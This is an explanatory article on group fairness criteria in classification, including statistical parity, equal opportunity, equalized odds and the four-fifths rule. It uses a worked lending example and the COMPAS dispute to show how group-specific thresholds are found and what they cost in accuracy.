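# Statistical Parity and Equal Opportunity in Classification: Group-Specific Thresholds and Their Cost in Accuracy

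## Scores, thresholds and the rates on which groups are compared

A classifier is any rule that gives each person a yes or a no, such as a decision on a loan or on admission. Statistical parity and equal opportunity are two standards for comparing a classifier's decisions across groups. Statistical parity holds when the same share of every group receives a yes. Equal opportunity holds when the same share of every group's qualified members receives a yes, where the qualified are those who would repay the loan or finish the degree. A single rule for everyone usually meets neither standard. A decision-maker can meet either standard by setting a separate cutoff for each group, but this usually lowers accuracy. The debate over whether that trade is worthwhile depends on a few rates, all calculated from one table of decisions and outcomes.

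### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers of this kind work in two steps. A statistical model first gives each person a score, ideally the probability that the person's true outcome is positive. The decision-maker then picks a threshold and says yes to everyone whose score is above it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which introduced the term equal opportunity to machine learning, uses credit scores as its running example.

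In this example, a lender has 3,000 applicants, 2,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B. A positive outcome means repaying the loan. Each score is the applicant's true probability of repaying, so 800 of the 1,000 people in group A who score 0.8 would repay.

| Group | Score | People | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| A | 0.2 | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
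| B | 0.8 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| B | 0.4 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 0.2 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| B | 0.02 | 500 | 10 | 490 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender accepts only the applicants with a score of 0.8. Each applicant falls into one of four cells. An accepted applicant who would repay is a true positive, and one who would default is a false positive. A rejected applicant who would have repaid is a false negative, and one who would have defaulted is a true negative.

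| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 800 | 160 |
| False positives | 200 | 40 |
| False negatives | 200 | 90 |
| True negatives | 800 | 710 |
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| Statistical rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.3% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% |

The base rate is the share of a group whose true outcome is positive, and the lender's decisions don't affect it. The statistical rate, or selection rate, is the share of the group that the lender accepts. The true positive rate is the share accepted among people who would repay, which is 800 of 1,000 in A and 160 of 250 in B. The false positive rate is the share accepted among people who would default, which is 200 of 1,000 in A and 40 of 750 in B. Accuracy is the share of acceptances and rejections that are correct. The lender makes 2,470 correct decisions out of 3,000 across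 both groups, or 82.3%.

A "positive" outcome need not be a good one. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, count failure on parole as the positive outcome because the assessment is meant to detect failure. In that setting a high false positive rate burdens the group, whereas a false positive at the bank is a loan to someone who could not repay it. With real data, the bottom two cells of the table have to be estimated, because nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

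### Where to put the threshold

If an applicant will repay with probability *p*, accepting is correct with probability *p* and rejecting with probability 1 − *p*, so accepting is more likely to be correct exactly when *p* is above 0.5. Since this holds for each applicant separately, a threshold of 0.5 on the true probability gives the highest accuracy that any rule can reach with that information. In the example, this threshold gives 2,470 correct decisions. If the lender lowers it just past 0.4, another 100 people in B get loans, of whom 40 repay and 60 default, and the number of correct decisions falls to 2,450. If it is raised above 0.8, the lender rejects everybody and the number falls to 1,750.

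Accuracy counts both kinds of error as equally bad, and often they are not. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the case of a large credit card transaction: refusing it can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate, because a fraud would cost so much more than an annoyed customer. The general rule is to choose whichever decision has the lower expected cost. Accepting an applicant risks a false positive with probability 1 − *p*, and rejecting risks a false negative with probability *p*. If the two errors cost C_FP and C_FN, the expected costs are equal when

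*p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN),

and that value is the best threshold. Equal costs give 0.5. False positives four times as costly as false negatives give 4/5, or 0.8, in the example of Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, apply the same reasoning to judges who must decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. If preventing a violent crime is worth twice the cost of detaining one person, the judge should detain anyone with at least a 50% chance of committing one; if it is worth four times as much, the threshold drops to 25%. So the threshold expresses a judgment about costs, and one number serves for everybody only if the costs are the same for everybody.

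Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. Each group has its own curve. At a threshold of 0.5, the lender has a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80% in A, compared with 5.3% and 64% in B. At 0.1, the lender accepts everyone in A, so both of A's rates are 100%, while B's rise to 34.7% and 96%. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the curve as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The lender's scores have an AUC of 80% in A and 90% in B.

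All this assumes that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a positive outcome. Forecasters call this property calibration. When a forecaster's predictions are calibrated, it rains on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. In work on fairness, calibration usually means that people with the same score have positive outcomes equally often in every group. The lender's scores are calibrated in both senses.

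Scores can be calibrated even if they leave out useful information about individuals. Suppose the lender ignored everything it knew about individuals in B and gave all 1,000 the group's average score, 0.25. The scores would still be calibrated, since a quarter of those people do repay. But the lender would reject everyone in B, the group's true positive rate would fall from 64% to zero, and correct decisions in B would fall from 870 to 750. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could deliberately discriminate this way by scoring applicants on their zip code alone and ignoring income and credit history. They compare the tactic to redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods.

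### Why one threshold gives unequal rates

In the example, the lender applies the same standard to everyone. Applicants with a score of 0.8 get the loan whichever group they belong to, and they are equally likely to repay. The rates still differ because the two groups' scores are distributed differently. Half of A scores above 0.5 but only a fifth of B does, and these shares are the groups' statistical rates. The true positive rates depend on how many of each group's repayers have high scores. In A, 800 of the 1,000 repayers have a score of 0.8. In B, 160 of the 250 do, and the other 90 have low scores. Low-scoring people sometimes repay, and because a larger share of B scores low, they make up 36% of B's repayers, against 20% of A's.

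The model ranks B's members better than A's, as measured by AUC, and is also more accurate in B, so the gap is not a sign that it predicts badly for B. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the general argument using what they call risk distributions, the spread of true probabilities within a group. A group's base rate is the average of its risk distribution. Two groups with different base rates must therefore have different distributions, whatever features the model uses, and a common threshold will normally leave different shares of the two groups above it. The shares can differ even when the base rates are equal, because one distribution may be bunched around the average while the other stretches toward zero and one.

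Economists call this difficulty infra-marginality. Whether a lender holds two groups to the same standard depends on the applicants at the margin, those who only just get a loan or only just miss it. Statistical rates and error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, most of whom are far from it. A gap in these rates can therefore occur whether the lender's standard is uniform or biased.

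### Why deleting the group attribute does not close the gap

Keeping race or sex out of the model could matter in the example only by changing the scores, since the lender's threshold already makes no reference to group. The remaining features usually carry much of the same information. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls this redundant encoding and lists it among the ways of defeating "fairness through blindness". Its example is a social network on which a user deletes the fields for sex and sexual interest. A male user's friendships can still reveal his sexual interest, because the stated preferences of his male friends predict his own.

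*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose system has no data on skin color but learns that people from one postcode tend to default on loans. If the postcode's residents come mostly from one ethnic group, the system can use postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, adds surnames and occupations as further stand-ins, and notes that a feature can reveal little about group membership on average and still identify some members of a group almost perfectly.

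Free text can encode gender almost completely. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) converted the essays, résumés, transcripts and letters from 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy into embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They left out the gender field, but a simple model could still predict each applicant's gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. When they obscured names, pronouns, titles and other gendered words before making the embeddings, the AUC was still 81.3%.

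How much information about race survives redaction evidently depends on the material, and redaction worked better on police reports. California requires prosecutors to make some charging decisions without seeing a suspect's race, and *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tests a tool that removes names and explicit mentions of race and skin tone from the narratives. The redacted narratives supported only a weak guess at race, not much better than one based on the county's demographics, the alleged offense and the structure of the report.

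A designer could go further and remove every feature that correlates with the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel object that nearly every commonly used variable does to some degree, including ones that are obviously relevant to the decision, such as education in hiring. Removing all information about the group would also make the groups' score distributions identical and their statistical rates equal. Isley and colleagues prove this for admissions, and warn that it can penalize whichever group is in fact better qualified. Removing this information therefore produces statistical parity, and it too reduces accuracy.

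### From test fairness to COMPAS

These rates are older than machine learning. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces them to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which American employers and colleges had to ask whether their tests discriminated. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal chances of success on the job unequal chances of being hired. Applying a single threshold to everyone's true probability of success avoids this. T. Anne Cleary, who worked on college admissions, called a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for a group, an idea close to calibration.

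Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that fairness depended on how an institution used a test, and that two groups might need different thresholds. He wanted the ratio of people accepted to people who would succeed to be the same in each group. For the lender, this ratio is 1 in A and 0.8 in B. He also saw that a standard based on individual predictions would always conflict with one based on group outcomes. Nancy Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973. In 1976, Petersen and Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates together, a condition now known as equalized odds.

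The research then largely stopped. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this to the lack of any way to choose among the competing definitions, and several of the researchers had come to think that the choice depended on values that statistics could not supply. Even so, in 1981 the United States Employment Service began ranking test-takers by percentile within their own ethnic group, which has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each group. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

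Computer scientists came to the subject afresh. The earliest paper that Hardt and colleagues cite for statistical parity is by Calders and colleagues (2009). Dwork and colleagues (2012) examined the condition carefully and found it insufficient. A firm could satisfy it by picking members of one group at random instead of picking the qualified ones, and so build up a bad track record for that group. Dwork and colleagues proposed that people who are similar for the task should receive similar decisions, which leaves open who decides what counts as similar.

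The subject came to public attention in 2016 through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It draws on more than 100 factors, including age, sex and criminal history. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) note in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that race is not among them. Journalists at ProPublica nevertheless found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. The developers replied that false positive rates were the wrong measure, and that high-risk and low-risk labels were each correct about equally often for black and white defendants.

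Both sides had computed their figures correctly, but from different fractions of the same table. The lender's case is partly similar, because 80% of accepted applicants repay in either group but the true and false positive rates differ. Berk and colleagues show how this happens with two invented tables. In the first, half of 1,000 women fail on parole, and every error rate is 40%. The second, for men, doubles the number who fail and keeps the false positive and false negative rates at 40%. The share of wrong predictions then falls to 25% among predicted failures and rises to 57% among predicted successes. Chouldechova proved that no tool can equalize both pairs of measures across groups when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores. In October 2016 Hardt and colleagues published their definition of equal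 opportunity, the condition that Cole had proposed for tests in 1973.

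## The fairness conditions: definitions, relaxed versions and the case for each

Each fairness condition requires one or two of the rates in the lender's table to be equal across groups. To write the conditions as equations, let *f* = 1 when the classifier gives a person a yes and *f* = 0 when it gives a no, and let *Y* = 1 when the person's true outcome is positive. Then Pr[*f* = 1 | A, *Y* = 1] is the probability of a yes for a member of group A whose true outcome is positive.

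### The conditions as equations

Statistical parity compares all members of each group:

Pr[*f* = 1 | A] = Pr[*f* = 1 | B].

The lender accepts 50% of A and 20% of B, so its rule violates statistical parity. The condition also requires each group's share of the loans to match its share of the applicants. Group B makes up a third of the applicants but gets only 200 of the 1,200 loans, or a sixth. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves that matching the makeup of the people selected to the makeup of the population is equivalent to statistical parity, and lists several other names for the condition, including demographic parity, equal acceptance rate and benchmarking. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also calls it independence, because the decision is then statistically independent of the group.

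Equal opportunity compares only the people whose true outcome is positive:

Pr[*f* = 1 | A, *Y* = 1] = Pr[*f* = 1 | B, *Y* = 1].

Among applicants who would repay, 80% in A and 64% in B get a loan. Some papers, including *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023), call equal opportunity true positive rate parity. It is equivalent to equal false negative rates, where the false negative rate is the share of repayers the lender rejects, here 20% in A and 36% in B.

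Predictive equality makes the same comparison among people whose true outcome is negative, so it requires equal false positive rates:

Pr[*f* = 1 | A, *Y* = 0] = Pr[*f* = 1 | B, *Y* = 0].

Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The lender's rule meets none of these conditions exactly.

| Condition | People compared | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Ratio | Difference |
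|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone | 50% | 20% | 0.40 | 30 points |
| Equal opportunity | Would repay | 80% | 64% | 0.80 | 16 points |
| Predictive equality | Would default | 20% | 5.3% | 0.27 | 14.7 points |

The three rates are linked, because the people a lender accepts are either repayers or defaulters. For each group,

statistical rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

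Suppose the lender achieved equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. It would then accept 50% of A but only 35% of B, because B contains fewer repayers. When base rates differ, equalized odds and statistical parity can both hold only if the classifier accepts repayers and defaulters at the same rate, which makes its decisions unrelated to repayment. Equal opportunity and statistical parity are easier to combine. The lender could accept 80% of repayers and 50% of all applicants in both groups, but B's false positive rate would have to be 40%, twice A's.

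A classifier can meet any of these conditions and still be useless. A lender that accepts or rejects every applicant meets all four. Researchers therefore treat the conditions as constraints and look for the most accurate rule that satisfies the chosen condition.

### Allowing a gap

Exact equality is a demanding standard, and much of the literature works with a relaxed condition. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, give a general form. Each group *i* has a performance *q_i*, which can be its statistical rate, Pr[*f* = 1 | group *i*], or its true positive rate, Pr[*f* = 1 | group *i*, *Y* = 1]. A rule passes at level τ, a number between 0 and 1, if

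min *q_i* / max *q_i* ≥ τ.

For the lender, the ratio of statistical rates is 20/50, or 0.4, and the ratio of true positive rates is 64/80, or 0.8. At τ = 0.8, the loans just meet the condition on true positive rates but fall well short of the one on statistical rates. With more than two groups, each ratio is the lowest rate divided by the highest.

Setting τ = 1 forces all the rates to be equal, which gives the exact conditions. The constraint on statistical rates then becomes statistical parity, and the constraint on true positive rates becomes equal opportunity, even where a paper does not use that name.

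The same form covers other rates, including accuracy and the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted people whose true outcome is negative. Statistical rates and true positive rates are mathematically simpler than the false discovery rate because their denominators stay fixed. B has 1,000 members and 250 repayers whatever rule the lender uses, but the number of people accepted, which is the denominator of the false discovery rate, changes with the rule.

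The term "statistical rate" has two meanings. In the general form above, it is one group's acceptance rate, so the lender has a statistical rate of 0.5 in A and 0.2 in B. *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (Celis and Keswani, 2019) defines it instead as the ratio between two groups' acceptance rates, which would give the lender a single statistical rate of 0.4. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) uses both senses. A reported statistical rate of 0.8 could mean that a classifier accepts 80% of a group, or that the least accepted group's rate is 80% of the most accepted group's. Here the term always means one group's rate.

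### The four-fifths rule

The best-known value of τ, 0.8, comes from American employment law. In 1978 federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which compare hiring rates by race, sex and ethnic group. Their four-fifths rule, as quoted in *Fair Regression* (2019), requires each group's selection rate to be at least four-fifths "of the rate for the group with the highest rate". In this rule, τ applies to statistical rates. An employer with the lender's numbers that kept accepting 50% of A would have to accept at least 40% of B, twice the current share.

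An employer that falls below four-fifths can still defend its procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The guidelines explain how to show this, according to the National Law Review. The federal personnel office, OPM, reports that the Justice Department found the guidelines unlawful in June 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as close to withdrawing them.

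Researchers have turned the rule into formulas that are not quite equivalent. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) divides the minority's acceptance rate by the majority's and requires a ratio of at least 0.8. An employer that accepted 20% of the majority and 50% of the minority would pass with a ratio of 2.5. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) applies the limit in both directions, so the same employer would fail with a ratio of 0.4. The two-sided version is closer to the wording of the guidelines, which compare each group's rate with the highest group's rate.

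### Ratios and differences

The other common relaxation limits the difference between the groups' rates instead of their ratio, so a rule passes if the largest difference between any two groups is at most some tolerance ε. Dwork and colleagues already included such a tolerance when they defined statistical parity "up to bias ε", which for a yes-or-no decision means that two groups' acceptance rates differ by at most ε.

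Ratios and differences can rank the same gaps in opposite orders. Of the three gaps in the table, the one in false positive rates is the largest by ratio and the smallest by difference. The reason is that the false positive rates themselves are low. If *M* is the highest rate and *m* the lowest, then

*M* − *m* = *M* × (1 − *m*/*M*),

so a small *M* makes the difference small however unequal the rates are in proportion. Since *M* is at most 1, any rule with a ratio of at least 0.8 has a gap of at most 20 points. The reverse does not hold. Acceptance rates of 20% and 1% are 19 points apart, but their ratio is 0.05.

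An employer that hires 2% of one group and 1% of another has a gap of one percentage point and a ratio of 0.5. The ratio seems more informative here, because applicants from the second group have half the chance of being hired. A lender that accepts 95% of one group and 77% of another has a gap of 18 points and a ratio of 0.81, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. In this case the ratio alone doesn't show the important fact that the lender rejects 23% of the second group and 5% of the first.

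More generally, switching from counting acceptances to counting rejections can change a ratio but not the size of a difference. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) measures violations of equal opportunity by differences, so true positive rates and false negative rates give violations of the same size. In the original example the gap is 16 points either way. The ratio is 0.8 for true positive rates but 0.56 for false negative rates, so the lender would pass a four-fifths test on the repayers it accepts and fail one on the repayers it turns away.

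### The 2016 argument for equal opportunity

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds as replacements for statistical parity, which they thought had two serious flaws. One is that it doesn't constrain which members of each group are accepted. The lender could accept the 1,000 people in A who score 0.8 and the 500 people in B who score 0.02. That is exactly half of each group, but only 10 of the 500 borrowers from B would repay.

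A lender that wanted accurate decisions would not choose those 500 on purpose, but Hardt and colleagues point out that something similar can happen unintentionally when there is little training data on a group. If the lender knew nothing about individuals in B, it would have to pick its 500 borrowers at random, and about 125 of them would repay, compared with 240 of the 500 highest scorers in the original example. The problem is visible in the true positive rates in both cases, since B's is 4% if the lender picks the lowest scorers and about 50% if it picks at random, compared with 80% in A.

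Dwork and colleagues had made the same criticism with different examples. In one, the most talented students of a minority study engineering and the most talented students of the majority study finance. An organization that recruits from economics courses can hire equal shares of both groups and still miss the minority's best candidates. In another, a firm interviews enough minority applicants to satisfy auditors but takes less care to interview the strongest ones.

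The second flaw is that statistical parity rules out perfect predictions when base rates differ. If the lender knew exactly who would repay, it could accept only the 1,000 repayers in A and the 250 in B. Its acceptance rates would then be 50% and 25%, a ratio of 0.5, which fails even the four-fifths rule. To reach exact parity with the fewest errors, it would have to lend to another 250 people in B who it knew would default. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because decisions that match the true outcomes "can hardly be considered discriminatory".

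Equal opportunity and equalized odds both allow perfect predictions. They also become easier to satisfy as predictions improve, which is the basis of an argument that they give lenders a reason to collect better data. Suppose a lender's data identify reliable borrowers in A better than in B. Under an unconstrained rule, the harm from the weaker data falls on reliable borrowers in B, who are denied loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender shares the harm because it has to accept riskier applicants in B or turn away good ones in A until it collects better data. Under statistical parity, better data would help only up to a point, since the 250 wrong decisions remain even with perfect predictions.

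Equalized odds is the stricter of the two replacements. It requires both false positive and false negative rates to be equal across groups, so Hardt and colleagues favor it where a model might perform well only on the majority. Equal opportunity drops the requirement for people whose true outcome is negative, which usually allows more accurate or more profitable decisions.

### The case for statistical parity

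Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments of both papers and judged the case against statistical parity "rather weak". Part of that case is weaker in practice. The objection about unqualified borrowers shows that statistical parity is insufficient on its own, but a lender can combine it with a rule of accepting the highest scorers in each group. That lender would not choose the 500 people with scores of 0.02. This reply does not answer the objections about poor data on a group and about perfect predictions.

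The main practical argument for statistical parity is that it needs no information about true outcomes. An auditor can compute the lender's statistical rates from a list of applicants, their groups and the decisions. To compute the true positive rates, the auditor would also need the outcomes of rejected applicants, which are unobserved. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) considers statistical parity especially relevant where reliable outcomes are hard to obtain and a positive decision is desirable, with employment and credit among its examples. Recorded outcomes can also be biased, in which case equal opportunity carries the bias into the decisions.

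Dwork and colleagues criticized statistical parity but also saw uses for it. It deals directly with redundant encoding, because decisions cannot favor one group overall, whatever stand-ins for group membership the model uses. In another of their examples, a seller of credit shows one advertisement to people with high credit scores and a less attractive one to people with low scores. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and nine-tenths of its members have low scores, as do an equal number of people from the majority. A seller who wanted to avoid the minority could make the low-score advertisement openly hostile. That would drive away 90% of the minority and only 10% of the majority, even though people with similar scores would see the same advertisement. Statistical parity would prevent this, because both groups would have to see each advertisement at the same rate.

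There is also a moral argument for statistical parity, based on why the groups differ. One view behind affirmative action is that present qualifications understate the potential of people who had less access to schooling or money, so the strongest members of each group should count as comparable. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) examine a more precise version, which requires statistical parity exactly when differences in features such as grades and test scores come from unjust social disparities or measurement errors. They reject this rule using two counterexamples and conclude that the justice of those differences cannot alone determine whether statistical parity is required. *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) reports the standard objections that statistical parity is not meritocratic and reduces efficiency,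 and adds that it may discriminate against qualified candidates when a legitimate factor explains the gap between groups.

Conditional statistical parity is meant as a compromise, requiring equal rates only among people who are alike on factors that the decision-maker considers legitimate. For example, a court would have to detain equal shares of black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions. Its effect depends on which factors count as legitimate. If the credit score does, the lender already satisfies the condition, since it accepts everyone who scores 0.8 and nobody else, and the acceptance rates remain 50% and 20%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues still consider the condition an improvement on withholding race from the algorithm, which they say does not necessarily reduce racial disparities.

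### Who has a claim to the decision

Equal opportunity faces an objection similar to the first one against statistical parity, because it places no limit on false positives. Suppose the lender keeps its rule in A and accepts 80% of B at random. About 80% of B's repayers would get loans, the same as in A, so equal opportunity would hold. But about 600 of the 800 loans in B would go to people who default. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) describes equal true positive rates as making a model equally accurate across groups, which is true only for people who qualify. The lender would classify 80% of A's applicants correctly, but only 35% of B's. Equalized odds would rule this out, since the false positive rate would be 80% in B and 20% in A.

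Equal opportunity leaves out people whose true outcome is negative, which is easiest to defend when they have no claim to a positive decision. Hardt and colleagues call the positive outcome in such cases the "advantaged" one, for example repaying a loan, being admitted to college or being promoted. They reason that people who would repay a loan deserve an equal chance of getting one, whereas people who would default do not have the same complaint if refused.

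In pretrial detention, by contrast, a positive decision is a harm. Corbett-Davies and colleagues let *Y* = 1 stand for a defendant who would commit a violent crime if released, and *f* = 1 for a decision to detain. Equal true positive rates would mean that courts detain the same share of dangerous defendants in each group. This may matter to potential victims, but it does nothing for defendants who are not dangerous, who are the ones with a claim to release. *Average Individual Fairness* (2019) argues that in incarceration the people harmed by the classifier's errors are its false positives, so equal false positive rates spread the harm proportionately.

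Predictive equality is therefore the condition that protects these defendants. It is equal opportunity with the labels swapped. If release is the positive decision and staying out of trouble is the positive outcome, the true positive rate is the share of harmless defendants whom the court releases, which is one minus the false positive rate under the original labels. Swapping the labels does not change statistical parity or equalized odds. ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS concerned false positive rates, so under the swapped labels it was a complaint about unequal opportunity for release.

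Swapping the labels affects any test based on ratios, but not the exact form of statistical parity. Suppose a court detains 10% of harmless defendants in one group and 20% in another. The ratio of detention rates is 0.5, which fails at τ = 0.8. The ratio of release rates is 80/90, or 0.89, which passes. The difference is 10 percentage points in both cases. For decisions that impose a harm, a ratio therefore means little unless one knows which outcome it compares.

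When there are more than two possible outcomes, there may be no single advantaged outcome. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) extends equal opportunity to this case by requiring that, within each class, the model correctly classify the same share of members from every group. With only two classes, applying this requirement to both is equivalent to equalized odds.

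All these conditions concern averages over groups, so they guarantee little to any particular person. Suppose half of all harmless defendants are blue and half are green, and each color is half men and half women. Among these defendants, a court detains every blue man and every green woman and releases the rest. The false positive rate is then 50% for blue people, green people, men and women, so predictive equality holds by color and by sex even though every harmless blue man is detained.

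## How group-specific thresholds are found for each condition

The lender can meet any of these conditions without retraining its model by keeping the scores and changing only the rule that turns them into decisions. Researchers call this post-processing. The lender generally needs past data with each person's score, group and true outcome to set the new rule, but only the score and group to apply it to a new applicant. Hardt and colleagues preferred this approach because it avoids changing the existing training process, which may be complicated.

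### Statistical parity

To equalize statistical rates, the lender accepts the same top percentage of each group:

1. Rank the members of each group by score.
2. Choose a percentage, accept that share of each group from the top down, and count the correct decisions.
3. Repeat with other percentages and keep the one that gives the most correct decisions.

The lowest accepted score in each group then becomes that group's threshold.

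In the example, each extra percentage point adds 20 people from A and 10 from B. Up to 20%, everyone the lender adds has a score of 0.8, so every point raises the number of correct decisions. Between 20% and 30%, the extra people in B score 0.4, and each point gains 12 correct decisions in A but loses 2 in B. Between 30% and 50%, the extra people in B score only 0.2 and the loss grows to 6, still less than the gain of 12 in A. Past 50%, A has nobody left at 0.8 and the lender loses correct decisions in both groups, so the best percentage is 50%. The lender can stop searching there because each further point adds people with the same or lower scores, so no later point can produce a gain.

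A's threshold stays at 0.5, while B's falls below 0.2, for example to 0.1. B's statistical rate rises from 20% to 50%, its true positive rate from 64% to 96%, and its false positive rate from 5.3% to 34.7%. This reverses the gap among applicants who would repay, with 96% of B's now getting loans compared with 80% of A's.

In real data too, groups with equal rates of positive predictions can have very different true positive rates. Arthur, Yussif and colleagues (2026), in *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naïve Bayes*, set each group's threshold at the percentile that matched the overall positive rate. On Adult, a standard data set for predicting who earns more than $50,000, the ratio of men's and women's positive prediction rates was 1.000, but their true positive rates differed by 21.7 percentage points.

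The lender can run this procedure without knowing who repaid if its scores are calibrated within each group. It can then count 80% of the people who score 0.8 as repayers. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (2022) fits its statistical-parity rule this way, using only people's features and groups.

The four-fifths rule requires less. With A's acceptance rate at 50%, the lender has to accept 40% of B, or 400 people. It can accept the 300 who score 0.8 or 0.4 and a randomly chosen 100 of the 200 who score 0.2, which gives B a true positive rate of 88% and a false positive rate of 24%. The lender could instead lower A's rate, but each percentage point would lose 12 correct decisions in A and gain only about 5 in B.

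### Equal opportunity

For equal opportunity, the lender draws a horizontal line across the groups' ROC curves. The height of the line is a true positive rate, and the point where it crosses a group's curve gives the threshold that produces that rate for the group. The lender adds up the cost of the errors made at these thresholds, then moves the line up or down to find the height where the total cost is lowest.

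That height is 80% in the example. The line meets A's curve at the original threshold of 0.5 and B's at a threshold, such as 0.3, low enough to include the people who score 0.4. B's true positive rate is then 80%, the same as A's. Its statistical rate is 30%, compared with 50% in A, and its false positive rate is 13.3%, compared with 20%.

The cost is a convex function of the height, so the lender does not have to try every height. To raise a group's true positive rate, the lender has to accept applicants with lower scores. At a score of 0.8, it accepts one defaulter for every four repayers. At 0.4 it accepts three defaulters for every two repayers, at 0.2 four for every one, and at 0.02 49 for every one. Each additional repayer costs at least as much as the one before, which makes each group's cost convex, and the sum of convex costs is also convex. Hardt and colleagues show this geometrically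 by drawing a straight line that touches a group's ROC curve at its most profitable point. The cost at any height is proportional to the horizontal gap between that line and the curve.

Any local minimum of a convex cost is also its global minimum, so the lender can use ternary search. It compares the cost at two true positive rates, one-third and two-thirds of the way up the range. In the example, a rate of 33% leads to about 938 wrong decisions and a rate of 67% to about 633. Because the cost is lower at 67%, the minimum cannot lie below 33%, and the lender discards the bottom third of the range. It then repeats the comparison on the remaining range. Twelve rounds narrow the range to less than one percentage point.

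### Equalized odds

Equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well as equal true positive rates, so all the groups must sit at the same point on the ROC plot. One threshold per group generally cannot achieve this, because each threshold sets both rates at once. If the lender chooses B's threshold to match A's true positive rate of 80%, B's false positive rate is 13.3%, while A's is 20%. Separate thresholds work only where the groups' ROC curves meet. In the example, B's curve lies above A's everywhere except at the two corners, where the lender accepts nobody or everybody.

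Hardt and colleagues get around this by randomizing. Suppose the lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant in B to choose between a threshold of 0.3 and one of 0.1. The first gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 13.3%, and the second gives 96% and 34.7%. The mixture gives the averages, 88% and 24%. The lender can reach any point on the straight line between these two points by changing the odds. It can reach any point between B's curve and the diagonal, where decisions ignore the score, by mixing other pairs of points.

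The point has to lie in this area for every group, so the lowest curve sets the limit. In the example, that curve is A's, because the model ranks A's members less accurately. The lender looks for the point on it with the fewest errors, which is A's original point, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. If the curves crossed, the lowest curve could belong to different groups in different parts of the plot.

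The lender can keep A's threshold but has to make B's decisions worse. One way is to apply a threshold of 0.3 to each applicant in B with probability 90%, and otherwise ignore the score and approve the loan with probability 80%. B's true positive rate stays at 80%, because both rules approve 80% of repayers. Its false positive rate becomes 0.9 × 13.3% + 0.1 × 80%, which is 20%. An applicant in B who scores 0.8 or 0.4 has a 98% chance of a loan, and anyone who scores lower has an 8% chance. On average, 40 of the 500 people who score 0.02 get a loan.

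The lender accepts the same 200 repayers in B as under equal opportunity, but 150 defaulters instead of 100, and nobody in A benefits. Philosophers call this effect leveling down, and the developers of Fairlearn, an open-source Python toolkit, warn about it. The condition is usually defended on the grounds that it rewards better data. Here that means better data on A, because A's curve sets the limit.

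The table shows B's rates under each rule. A's stay at 50%, 80% and 20% throughout.

| Rule | B's statistical rate | B's true positive rate | B's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for everyone | 20% | 64% | 5.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 30% | 80% | 13.3% |
| Equalized odds | 35% | 80% | 20% |
| Four-fifths rule | 40% | 88% | 24% |
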